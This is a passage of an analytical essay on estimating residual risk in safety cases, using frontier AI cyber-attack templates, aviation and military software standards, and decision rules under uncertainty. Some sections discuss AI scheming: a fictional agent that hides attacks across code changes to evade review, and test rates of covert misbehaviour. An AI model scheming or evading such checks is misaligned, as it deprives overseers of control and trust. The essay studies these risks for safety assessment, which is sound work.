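Another part of the argument is that damage will be limited, because no past novel attack caused losses above $1 billion in the seven days after its detection, so an AI-enabled one won't either. This assumes that future attacks will resemble past ones, which is hard to defend for attacks that are novel by definition. The seven days also start at detection, so if an attack goes unnoticed for three months, the premise does not cover the losses in those months. Such a delay is ruled out only by the claim that monitoring detects attacks within a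 day, which is the claim in doubt.

### Monitoring for the unknown

Barrett and colleagues thought the doubt about detection would probably prove justified, since attackers sometimes exploit a vulnerability for a long time before anyone notices. To see how Assurance 2.0 would handle the doubt, they assumed that monitoring would eventually find novel attacks but sometimes take more than a day, and that this delay was minor enough to stay in the case as a residual doubt.

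The assessors would then have to estimate how often a novel attack would go undetected for more than a day, and how much harm it would do. But the developer had chosen monitoring because nobody could describe these attacks in advance. Barrett and colleagues call this a "conundrum" and suspect it applies to frontier AI more generally, because developers will often rely on monitoring to catch behaviour they can't predict. They suggest placing more emphasis on resilience.

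Their assumption that the doubt is minor is also circular. In Assurance 2.0, a doubt counts as minor only if its risk is below the threshold of concern, so calling it minor already requires the assessment they found so difficult. They made the assumption openly, to explore the method, but a developer who did the same in a real safety case would be assuming what the assessment is supposed to establish.

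The template's division of attacks contributes to the problem. Goemans and colleagues note that conventional and novel attacks are opposites, so together they cover every possible attack. This holds only because "novel" means everything that isn't conventional, including whatever the developer failed to think of. Assessors have very little to go on when they estimate the risk from that category.

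Assessors can still learn something about how long new attacks would go undetected. A developer could look up how long past attacks went unnoticed when they were new, or hire people to invent attacks and see how quickly the monitors react. Barrett and colleagues mention that automated analysis of dark-web chat groups could complement reports that companies' security centres share. Using both would improve detection if each often found attacks that the other missed. But assessors wouldn't learn how often entirely new attacks will come or how much harm they will do.

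### What 22% confidence means

To illustrate how confidence passes up through an argument, Barrett and colleagues assumed that the evidence gives 60% confidence in detection, 90% in revision and 80% in removal. Each step also relies on a side condition, for example that a rehearsal of the emergency procedure resembles a real emergency. With these conditions included, the figures fall to 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying them gives

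0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 ≈ 0.22,

so confidence in the whole claim is about 22%.

Multiplying in this way normally assumes that the steps are independent. Barrett and colleagues doubted that they were, since the same team and budget might serve all three. A more cautious method is to add the doubts. Here they are 52%, 19% and 44%, which comes to 115%, so this method does not guarantee any confidence.

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby re-examined the example and found that the product does not need independence here. The probability that all three steps succeed is always

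P(detection) × P(revision, given detection) × P(removal, given detection and revision).

They argued that the claims about revision and removal are already conditional in this way, because each step depends on the success of the earlier ones. If the three figures are levels of confidence in these conditional claims, their product is exact.

Of 100 developers about whom an assessor would be equally confident, about 48 would have monitoring that detects every novel attack within a day. Of those 48, 81% (about 39) would also revise their safety cases in time, and 56% of those 39 (about 22) would also remove the system in time. Developers with good monitoring may well tend to have good shutdown procedures too, but this doesn't affect the calculation, because the 56% applies only to developers that have already succeeded at the other two steps.

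The result therefore depends on which developers the person who supplied the 56% had in mind. If they were thinking of developers in general, the figure for developers with good monitoring might be 80%, and confidence in the whole claim would be 31%. The wording of the removal claim allows this misunderstanding because its one-day limit runs from the moment the safety claim becomes false, which could be before anyone has detected the attack.

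The product is also exact only as the confidence that all three steps succeed, not as the confidence that the developer meets the seven-day limit. A developer that takes two days to detect an attack, three to revise the case and one to remove the system would fail the first step but still finish in six days. If there are no delays between steps, confidence in meeting the seven-day limit should be at least 22% and could be considerably higher.

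Even a perfect calculation of this confidence would not reveal the risk, because none of the three figures depends on how often attacks come or what they cost. Suppose, pessimistically, that if the claim is false, every response comes too late. If there is one novel attack per century and a late response costs $10 million, the expected loss is

0.01 × 0.78 × $10 million = $78,000 a year.

If there are five attacks a year and each late response costs $2 billion, it is

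5 × 0.78 × $2 billion = $7.8 billion a year.

Confidence is 22% in both cases, but the second case has 100,000 times the risk of the first. Even at 99% confidence, the second case would have an expected loss of $100 million a year, over 1,000 times that of the first case at 22%.

### Four causes of failure

The same difficulty arises with hazards other than cyber attacks. One general cause is that nobody can identify the hazard, although assessors may know something about it. For example, if they know the likely targets of an attack, they can estimate how much harm a week without electricity would do to a city, however the attacker causes the outage. This helps them judge severity but not likelihood.

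Test results can also provide indirect evidence about hazards that nobody has identified. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model that can't manage those is unlikely to be dangerous in other ways. Similarly, a model that fails at basic hacking probably won't invent a new form of it. Once a model can do the basic tasks, this reassurance is gone, and novel attacks become more plausible. A government agency may also be able to identify hazards that the developer can't, because, as Goemans and colleagues mention, some methods of attack are secret for reasons of national security.

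Assessment can also fail because an adversary adapts. Adaptation makes past attacks a poor guide to future ones and distorts the records. If defenders find 90 attacks within a day and never find another ten, their records will include only the 90, all detected within a day.

One response is to assume a very capable adversary from the start. In their 2026 paper on understanding in AI safety decisions, Barrett and colleagues describe a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots but worries that the agent might scheme. They assume that the agent writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, fully knows the review process, and can spread an attack over any number of changes. The company would plant such attacks and measure how many its checks catch.

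This is better than assuming that reviewers will outwit the agent, because a test can prove it wrong. But people have to invent the planted attacks, and a capable agent might think of others. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that one of the main checks, which looks for attacks spread over several changes, has no standard precedent, so nobody can use past practice to decide how well it should perform. They call the required detection rate E and have not yet set it.

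A model's capabilities can also change after the assessment, because people can make it much better at a task by giving it tools, running it inside better software or training it further on examples. Attackers may have better examples than the developer. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting conservative limits on test scores, so that some improvement after release would not make the model dangerous, but the developer still has to guess how much improvement to allow for.

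RobotCorp's claim lasts three months and covers only a stated version of the model, the software around it and its permissions. If any of these changes, the agent must pass new tests before it can add code to the product again, though it can still propose code. The company can enforce this because it controls how the agent runs. The developer of an open-source model can retest after its own updates, but it can't stop an attacker from combining the model with tools released later, so the assessment would have to cover everything that anyone might add.

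The remaining cause is that the consequences may have no clear upper limit. Taking a model offline within seven days limits how long attackers can use it, but malicious software that the model wrote on the first day could keep spreading afterwards. RobotCorp has the same problem, because suspending the agent doesn't remove its code from robots that customers have already bought. The company would audit those robots and recall them if necessary. It would also build its robots with physical limits that the agent's code can't override. These would restrict the harm from any faulty code, including faults that nobody has imagined. A general-purpose model that anyone can use over the internet has no obvious equivalent.

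*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) considers a model whose deployment has a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of which "would appear to be infinite". Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinite, so a chance of one in ten would look no worse than one in a billion. Assessors can avoid this by using a finite figure, such as the number of people alive. Very small probabilities then matter a great deal, since a one in a billion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths. It is unclear whether anyone can know that the chance is that small.

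### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that a very low estimate of a catastrophic risk can be less informative than it looks. When a report concludes that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

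P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, bringing the total to just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported risk. If the catastrophe happened, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than extraordinarily bad luck.

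A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Errors can enter through the underlying theory, the model of the particular situation or the calculations. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear test predicted a yield of four to eight megatons. They were experts in a hard science and knew that the stakes were high, but the test released 15 megatons because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

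*Probing the Improbable* uses the safety of particle accelerators as its main example. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One influential analysis took about 30 steps to conclude that the probability was below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the reported risk.

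The argument turned out to be flawed. It relied on the survival of the Earth and other visible bodies despite similar natural collisions. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this flaw five years after the collider started running. Their estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. So experts can overlook an important flaw for years, but finding one does not mean that the danger was greater than they thought.

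The argument's biggest limitation is that it depends on P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the analysis is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" what this probability is for the Large Hadron Collider, a newer and more powerful accelerator. In the example with a reported risk of one in a billion, lowering this probability from one in 1,000 to one in a million would reduce the total risk to about two in a billion, only twice the reported risk. The formula shows that the original estimate is incomplete, but it replaces one unknown probability with another that may be harder to estimate.

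Doubt about a model need not raise the estimate. The forum post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of someone who calculates that Bob has a tiny chance of winning a lottery. The calculation could be wrong because the lottery is rigged, but there is no reason to think it is rigged in Bob's favour rather than someone else's, so this doubt doesn't change Bob's chance. Similarly, doubt about an analysis raises the estimate of a catastrophe only if there is some reason to think the catastrophe would be more likely if the analysis were wrong. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

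Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Even with a 90% chance that they were wrong and people should take reports at face value, the estimate in their example would rise from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

Additional arguments can reduce the problem. If two analyses each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The physicists who assessed black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used several arguments in this way. They argued that any black holes would quickly decay, and that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, which would make natural collisions a good test of their safety. They also argued that even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The benefit of adding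 arguments depends on their not sharing a mistake.

It does not seem useful to push a risk estimate far below the chance that the analysis behind it is wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of collider risks below one in 10⁴⁰. An estimate that low depends entirely on the physics being right, and any realistic chance of a mistake in the physics is far larger than one in 10⁴⁰.

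For most residual doubts in AI safety cases, nobody is claiming such tiny probabilities, and the adjustment matters less. Ord and colleagues note that it might change an estimate of 10% to 10.001%. But the formula is still useful when confidence in an argument is low. Suppose a developer will accept at most a one in 1,000 chance per year of a novel attack that costs over $1 billion, and treats 78% as the chance that the seven-day claim is false. Even if such an attack were impossible when the claim held, its yearly probability when the claim failed would have to be below

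0.001 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 0.0013,

or about one in 780. The developer would need an argument for that figure, and it could not rely on the seven-day response, because the figure applies only if the response fails.

### Whether residual risk analysis is feasible

The argument that people have to decide with whatever probabilities they have also comes up in the debate about AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the Challenger launch, where the engineers also had no large statistical trials, and points out that doing nothing is itself one of the options.

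That is a good reply to anyone who would ignore a risk because its probability is uncertain, but less helpful to a developer who wants to accept a residual doubt. The Challenger engineers' rough concerns were enough to justify a delay, but a rough estimate that includes high values can't show that a risk is below the threshold of concern.

Feakins and colleagues are more optimistic and write that "Residual risk analysis is feasible for frontier AI systems." They come from safety assurance and think that AI developers rely too much on testing finished models and should manage risks throughout development. They also criticise Goemans and colleagues for supporting the claim about novel attacks directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. Barrett and colleagues had by then written such an argument, the one with the seven-day limit, and discovered the problem with assessing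 it in the process.

The main example in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* concerns a model that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It has three steps:

1. The capability comes from information in the model's training data. The developer can't remove all of it, because there is too much data.
2. The developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. This method is imperfect, so the model needs further protection.
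3. The developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers, to reduce the remaining risk of harmful answers.

The person responsible for the risk may then accept that training on human feedback has made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

The example gives neither a likelihood nor a severity. It has no estimate of how many harmful requests get past both kinds of training, how much the answers would help someone make a weapon, or how many people might die. The responsible person accepts a different risk at the end, a side effect of the second step, and nobody decides whether the remaining risk from weapons is acceptable.

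In another example, which does include numbers, OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research reported that deliberative alignment reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues describe this as an implicit argument about risk reduction and suggest that the developer might accept the remaining risk. The percentages are rates of covert misbehaviour in tests, which are useful evidence that the method works. They do not measure the likelihood of harm, because the tests do not show how often a model in ordinary use would have the opportunity and motive to scheme, or whether anyone would stop it. The example also does not estimate severity, and a 1% rate could be trivial or disastrous depending on what the model does.

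The approach still has some use. Feakins and colleagues present the weapons example as a basic one, accept qualitative assessments, and expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to struggle with frontier AI. If "residual risk analysis" means recording what the developer did about each hazard, what risk remains and who accepted it, it is clearly feasible. Such a record would have improved Google DeepMind's scheming case. For named hazards, the list of mitigations could also be a starting point for estimating the risk. If tests showed that each of two kinds of training blocked 90% of the harmful requests that reached it, about 1% would get through both, and experts could then judge how much the answers to those requests would help an attacker.

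The list alone can't show a developer when to stop adding mitigations. A developer who has added two could always add a third, and nobody can tell whether the third is necessary without some idea of the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues answer with a British principle that lets a developer stop when the burden of further precautions would grossly outweigh the improvement. But this also requires a judgement about the size of the improvement. For the novel attacks in the seven-day claim, even writing the list is hard, because both kinds of training in the weapons example work against requests that the developer already recognises as harmful.

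## What can be done when no estimate is defensible

A safety team that can't estimate a residual risk may be able to make the estimate unnecessary by removing the doubt or limiting the harm that could result. Otherwise, the team can look for a different basis for releasing the system, or keep the system out of use.

### Removing the doubt

The US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, *MIL-STD-882E*, ranks ways of dealing with a hazard by effectiveness. The best is to choose a design without the hazard. If that isn't feasible, engineers should change the design to make an accident less likely or less severe, then consider devices that interrupt it, then warnings, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For the most severe hazards, they should avoid relying on this last group alone. The standard also has a probability level called "eliminated", which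 no amount of training or warning can reach. Engineers could reach it for the infusion pump by deleting the old debugging routine from the executable, but not by telling nurses to watch for a fast flow.

Another way to remove a doubt is to add evidence of a different kind. If the doubt is that reviewers wrongly dismissed some static-analysis alarms, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using a better theorem prover, which would leave fewer alarms to review, or adding a second method of analysis. A second round of human review might repeat the mistakes of the first.

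When the main software is too complex to trust, engineers can add a guard, a simpler component that checks the software's behaviour while it runs. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards where checking a result is easier than producing it. A nuclear protection system needs only a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure, and no detailed picture of the reactor core, so it can stop a dangerous excursion whose cause nobody foresaw. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise AI companies' safety frameworks for relying on adjustments to the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. But a guard needs a definition of safe behaviour that it can check. Safe behaviour is easy to define for a pump's flow rate but hard to define for a chemistry explanation, which might help either a student or a poisoner.

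Changing the system can also create new doubts. An aircraft designer who adds a fire suppression system has to consider what happens if that system fails.

Narrowing the permitted use avoids this problem if something enforces the limit. A company can stop an AI agent from reaching the internet by removing its network connection. A line in the terms of service is much weaker, because people use products in ways the developer never intended. Narrow limits also remove much of the reason for having a general-purpose model, so developers may resist them.

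### Bounding one factor

If the team can't remove the doubt, it can assume the worst about what it doesn't know and limit what it can control. This works best when the likelihood is unknown, because a probability can't exceed 1, whereas severity may have no maximum.

Suppose a company wants 30 AI agents to buy office supplies but can't estimate how often fraudsters will trick them. It gives each agent a separate account holding $3,000. An employee checks the payments every month before refilling the accounts. Even if fraudsters empty every account, the loss before the next check is at most

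30 × $3,000 = $90,000.

*MIL-STD-882E* classes a loss below $100,000 as "negligible" in severity, and its matrix rates the risk no higher than "medium", however often the loss occurs. The company doesn't need to estimate the probability of fraud to decide whether it could bear this loss.

The monthly check matters as much as the $3,000, because the company could lose $1.08 million in a year if the employee refilled the accounts without checking them. The standard classes a loss of that size as "critical", and the matrix would rate it "high" if it were frequent.

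The limit must also work independently of whatever is in doubt. A spending limit in the agent's instructions is no protection if the doubt is whether fraudsters can get the agent to ignore its instructions. The $90,000 also covers only money in the accounts. An agent might reveal customers' addresses or sign an expensive contract, and each would need its own limit.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects aircraft designers to eliminate significant latent failures where practical and to limit how long the others can last. A latent failure is one that nobody notices when it happens, such as a broken backup valve that matters only once the main valve fails. According to the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, one acceptable way to set the limit is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the exposure time at or below 1 in 1,000. If a backup valve fails once in 50,000 hours on average, it needs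 a check at least every 50 hours. The FAA prefers automatic checks, such as a test at power-up, to scheduled maintenance at long intervals.

This calculation needs a failure rate, but a pessimistic guess may be enough. If the valve might fail ten times as often, the designers can have it checked every five hours.

### Releasing in stages

A small first release limits exposure and produces evidence for a larger one. Bloomfield and Rushby use this to explain how regulators can reasonably certify a new aircraft after perhaps 1,000 test flights, even though the type may eventually make over 100 million. The tests only have to support a prediction for a small fleet's first six months. Each period without a failure then supports a prediction for the next period, when the fleet is larger.

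Suppose regulators are 90% confident that the type has no dangerous faults, and each stage doubles the total number of flights. Conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method described earlier, then gives at least a 97% chance of completing any one stage without a failure if all earlier flights went well. Ten stages would take the total from 1,000 flights to about a million.

If there is a 10% chance that an aircraft type has a fault that will eventually cause a failure, that chance is the same whether the fleet grows slowly or quickly. Staging helps because people can respond to the first failure while fewer aircraft are flying, and investigators can find the cause before the fleet grows. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which, under plausible assumptions, detecting and repairing faults significantly improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps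 flying and some repairs are imperfect.

If the first failure is a catastrophe, this benefit comes too late. Aviation reduces the danger by requiring that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, so a fault should usually cause a less serious incident first. The Boeing 737 Max lacked this protection. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the hazard of a single faulty sensor, which nobody had dealt with, led to fatal crashes. They blame Boeing's disregard for established safety requirements and weak oversight by the FAA, and conclude that their own methods need a genuine safety culture. This account of the 737 Max is fair, but it makes their explanation of aviation's success harder to test, because a defender could blame any crash on a poor safety culture.

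Even a small release of a frontier AI model might be too large. If the doubt is that the model could help someone start an epidemic, one such user is enough. Limiting access to 1,000 people makes it less likely that such a person is among them, but doesn't limit the size of the epidemic they could start.

Staging also fails if the system changes between stages. Flights with one version of the software are evidence about the next version only if someone can show that the changes don't matter. A developer that replaces its model every three months may never collect enough experience with any version to justify a much larger release. Attackers can undermine the evidence too, because someone who finds a weakness during the small release may gain more by saving it for the large one.

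### Requiring rigour instead of a probability

Most software safety standards require more careful development where a fault could do more harm, but not an estimate of the probability that a program contains a dangerous fault. *MIL-STD-882E* describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine and rules out basing it on historical data. Engineers instead combine the severity of the possible accident with the degree of control the software has over the hardware.

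There are five categories of software control. In the first, the software acts autonomously and nothing else can intervene in time. In the second, independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. In the third, someone or something else must complete the software's commands, and each hazardous condition must have redundant protection against it. In the fourth, the software only informs decisions, and in the fifth, it has no effect on safety.

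If the pump's software could kill a patient and nothing could stop it in time, the developers would have to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. A single independent cut-off that leaves time to intervene would not reduce this work. If a nurse also had to confirm each dose and every hazardous condition had redundant protection, the developers would not have to analyse the code.

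The standard states that this classification is not an assessment of risk. But if the developers of the autonomous pump skip any of the required work, they must record the software's contribution to risk as "high". The programme manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk. This prevents a team from treating a missing estimate as a low one.

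Aircraft and car manufacturers use similar schemes:

| | What determines the level | Levels, strictest first | What a stricter level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US military software** (MIL-STD-882E) | Severity and the software's degree of control | 1 to 5 | Analysis of more stages of development, down to the code |
| **Aircraft software** (DO-178C) | Severity of the failure's effect on the aircraft | A to E | More objectives, and more independent checking |
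| **Car electronics** (ISO 26262) | Severity, exposure and how easily the driver could keep control | D to A, then a level with no special requirements | Stricter development requirements |

Only the car standard's levels depend on a frequency, which is how often drivers are in the relevant situation rather than how often the software fails. *MIL-STD-882E* leaves more of the details to each programme. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) finds that the military standard does little to define specific mitigations for each level of risk, and describes how military projects could apply the car standard.

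The FAA's *AC 20-115D* describes DO-178C as a set of objectives, activities for meeting them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. Rapita Systems, which publishes a handbook on the standard, counts 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B and 62 at level C. The number that require independence falls much faster, from 33 at level A to 21 at B and eight at C. Levels A and C therefore differ mainly in how much of the work someone other than its author has to check.

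The FAA's reason for this approach is that engineers cannot find design errors in a complex system by testing it exhaustively, as they once could in a simple one. A complex system has too many states to test, or states that nobody can list. The FAA treats human error similarly and does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability that a crew will make a mistake. If specialists judge that the crew would recognise a warning and could respond without an excessive workload, the analysis may assume that the crew will respond correctly. Otherwise the designers must change the task or the system.

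Critics can object that little evidence connects a given amount of rigour to a given failure rate. Rapita Systems acknowledges that there is no agreed way to calculate the failure rate of design errors. Yet its own table shows a rate of at most one in a billion beside level A and one in 100,000 beside level C, so a reader could easily think that meeting nine more objectives, with more independent checks, makes software 10,000 times more reliable. *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008), a set of slides from an FAA conference, says that people had often improperly linked probabilities to these levels.

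The main reply is aviation's record. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the software met its specification and safety requirements. The accidents came from earlier mistakes, such as missing a hazard or specifying the wrong behaviour. A plausible reason the stricter levels help is that, at levels A to C, developers write detailed requirements between the overall requirements and the code. They can then check two small steps, which is easier than checking one large step.

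We can't tell from the record how much of this success is due to rigour. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that flight control systems recalculate their outputs many times a second, so the next few cycles can correct an occasional wrong value. Redundant components mask other defects. Software developed with equal care might do worse in a system where a single wrong output can cause harm. Rigorous verification also can't protect people from software that correctly implements a dangerous requirement.

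There is at least one way to get from the quality of development to a failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a worst-case analysis by Bishop and Bloomfield that starts from an estimate of the number of faults left at release. The basic calculation is short if each fault disappears once it has caused a failure. A fault that causes failures at a rate of λ per hour has a probability of e^(−λT) of still being there after T hours. Its expected contribution to the failure rate is then λe^(−λT), which is highest when λ = 1/T. With N faults, the expected failure rate after T hours is therefore at most

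N / (eT), where e ≈ 2.718.

With ten faults and 10,000 hours of use, the failure rate is at most one in about 2,700 hours. Halving the number of faults through better development would halve this bound. The number of faults is itself an estimate, though Bloomfield and Rushby refer to an empirically validated model that predicts it from the development process. The method supports modest claims far better than extreme ones, because even with a single fault, a bound of one failure in a billion hours would require about 370 million hours of use.

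Frontier AI has no equivalent standard, as Barrett and colleagues point out, so developers decide for themselves how much assurance is enough. Adopting an existing standard would be difficult. For an autonomous agent that could kill someone, the military standard would require its full set of analyses, including analysis of the agent's design and code. Engineers can read the code that runs a neural network, but the model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody can review as they would code. Under a strict reading, the work would be incomplete and the risk would be recorded as "high". That seems a reasonable default, and it would put pressure on developers to reduce the agent's control or add independent protection.

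### Arguing for resilience

Barrett and colleagues suggested that developers facing unforeseeable hazards might argue for resilience, but did not work out the argument. To make it, developers would have to show that people could contain the harm and recover from it, whatever the cause.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish resilience to events within the design basis (the worst conditions that engineers planned for) from resilience to events beyond it. Redundancy and fault tolerance often handle events within the design basis. Events beyond it include threats that people dismissed as incredible or never thought of, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider harder to handle. They also warn that the two kinds of resilience can conflict. More variety and spare resources may help systems handle surprises, but they cost more and can make the systems worse at handling expected faults.

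Evidence for resilience could come from testing how people cope with an effect, whatever caused it. Suppose a hospital claims it could manage without any of its infusion pumps for a day. It could run an unannounced drill on a ward with simulated patients, switch off every pump, and measure how long nurses take to start giving drugs by other means. The result would be relevant whether a bug, a cyber attack or a flood had disabled the pumps. Outsiders should choose some of the failures, because hospital staff may rehearse only what they already know how to handle. Records of how the hospital recovered from real surprises would also help.

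The drill assumes that everyone can see the pumps have stopped. If they kept running but delivered slightly too much of a drug, nobody would know there was anything to recover from, and the hospital would again depend on monitoring for unknown problems. A mechanical limit on the flow is better evidence of resilience in this respect, because it works even if nobody notices the fault.

The hospital would also need to show that recovery doesn't rely on whatever has failed. Backup records are useless during a network failure if staff can reach them only through that network. Bloomfield and Rushby cite research on "normal accidents", which found that accidents turn into catastrophes more easily when a system's parts are tightly coupled and interact in complex ways. They therefore want resilience measures to separate the parts rather than add connections between them.

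Some harms can't be reversed. Restoring a hospital's pumps doesn't bring back a patient who has died, and a company can't undo the theft of its secrets. Other harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in institutions, have no clear beginning. The team should state which harms its resilience argument excludes, and it needs another way to deal with them.

For a frontier AI developer, the hardest part is that other organisations control most of the resilience. After a novel cyber attack, recovery would depend on whether hospitals, banks and water companies kept offline backups and had practised using them. The developer can't require this and usually can't check it. Government exercises could provide some evidence, but an exercise with one country's banks would reveal little about hospitals elsewhere. The argument is much easier to make for a company that uses an AI system on its own premises and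 controls everything the system can damage.

### Declining or delaying deployment

If no other option is good enough, the team can recommend against deploying the system, at least for now. To decide this without a probability, the team needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty.

The precautionary principle has a modest version and a strict one. Under the modest version, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This answers a developer who says nobody has proved the danger, but it doesn't settle how much precaution is enough. The strict version forbids deployment until the developer shows that the system is safe. Its main problem is that delay can also be dangerous. If a new diagnostic tool might save lives, nobody can prove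 that withholding it is safe, so the rule, applied consistently, would forbid both deploying and withholding it.

Defenders can avoid the contradiction by applying the strict version only to catastrophic or irreversible harm. A hospital that delays a useful tool can usually adopt it later, whereas nobody can undo an epidemic. This is a good reason for extra caution about a few doubts, although the deaths of patients during the delay are also irreversible.

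A worst-case rule called maximin compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a hospital network is considering an AI tool that might contain a serious flaw, and expects these numbers of deaths over the next year:

| | No flaw | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Deploy now** | 800 | 1,100 |
| **Wait a year** | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Maximin favours waiting, because at worst waiting leads to 1,000 deaths and deploying leads to 1,100. The usual objection to the rule is that it would favour waiting even if the chance of a flaw were one in a million. Deploying leads to fewer expected deaths unless the chance of a flaw is above two-thirds.

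Another rule, minimax regret, looks at how much worse each choice could turn out than the best choice in the same circumstances, and picks the choice for which that difference is smallest. Deploying a flawed tool would lead to 100 more deaths than waiting, while waiting would lead to 200 more deaths than deploying a tool without the flaw, so the rule favours deployment. If deploying a flawed tool would lead to 2,000 deaths instead of 1,100, both rules would favour waiting. Deployment would then have fewer expected deaths only if the chance of a flaw were below one in six.

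These break-even figures can be useful even when nobody can defend an estimate, because the team only has to judge whether the probability is above or below one in six. If competent people disagree even about that, the case for waiting is much stronger when the possible loss is large and permanent.

Both worst-case rules also depend on which outcomes the team includes. Someone can imagine a disaster following almost any decision, including a decision to wait, so the most imaginative team member could determine the result. Limiting the comparison to credible outcomes solves this, but calling an outcome credible is already a rough judgement of its probability. Bloomfield and Rushby raise a related concern that the safety commitments AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 seemed to concentrate on worst cases without explaining how the cases were chosen. They want developers to study representative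 applications too, partly because minor harms can become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale.

Delaying the release is most useful when the team knows what it is waiting for. A year spent measuring test coverage on the executable, building a guard or running recovery drills could resolve a doubt or make an estimate possible. If the team only postpones the release, it will face the same decision a year later with the same evidence.

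## Adding up many small doubts

A finished safety case may contain dozens of residual doubts, each of which somebody has judged small enough to accept. Together they may still pose too much risk. If each of 50 unrelated doubts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a death, the chance of at least one death is nearly 5%.

Doubts can also combine. Suppose the infusion pump has a separate device that cuts off an excessive flow, and the team has a doubt about the pump's software and another about the cut-off. One assessor concludes that the software doubt poses no risk because the cut-off would protect the patient. Another concludes the same about the cut-off doubt because the cut-off matters only if the software fails. But if the software and the cut-off each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and they fail independently, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail, which neither assessment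 includes. When one part of a system protects against faults in another, the team should assess the doubts about both parts together.

### Four levels of residual risk

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts into four levels by comparing their risk with the threshold of concern, both singly and in groups:

| Level | Meaning | What the team must do |
|---|---|---|
| **Significant** | One doubt alone poses a risk above the threshold. | Remove or mitigate it. It can't stay in the case as a residual doubt. |
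| **Minor** | One doubt is below the threshold, but many like it might exceed it together. | Control how many there are. |
| **Manageable** | A class of minor doubts is below the threshold, given their number and combined severity. | Nothing more. The class may stay. |
| **Negligible** | Even many similar doubts are below the threshold together. | Nothing more. They may stay. |

At the final assessment, every remaining doubt must be negligible or belong to a manageable class. Calling a doubt "minor" is therefore provisional until someone has counted the doubts and considered their combined effect. For static analysis alarms that people have reviewed and dismissed, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that "10 might be OK, but not 100".

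The definitions compare each class with the threshold, but not the total. Suppose the threshold is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a death, and a case has four manageable classes with a 1 in 2,000 chance each. Every class passes, but the total is about 1 in 500. A team could also get a class that is too large to pass by splitting it, for instance by counting the alarms in each part of the program separately. The obvious remedy is to apply the threshold to the total and give each class a share of it, such as 1 in 4,000.

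### How many alarms are too many

Bloomfield and Rushby give no error rate for people who review alarms. As an illustration, suppose that reviewers wrongly dismiss a real fault 2% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. If every alarm marked a real fault, the chance of missing at least one fault among n alarms would be

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is about 18% for 10 alarms and 87% for 100.

These percentages are not yet a risk of harm, because most alarms may be false and a missed fault may never hurt anyone. Suppose that 10% of the alarms mark real faults, and that a missed fault has a 1% chance of killing a patient within ten years. Each alarm then adds

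0.1 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.00002,

or 1 in 50,000, to the chance of a death. Ten alarms add about 1 in 5,000 and 100 add about 1 in 500. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the team could accept about 50 alarms if it had no other doubts.

The limit of 50 depends on the three inputs. The team could estimate the share of real faults from earlier projects and the error rate by testing its reviewers, but the 1% would be little more than a guess.

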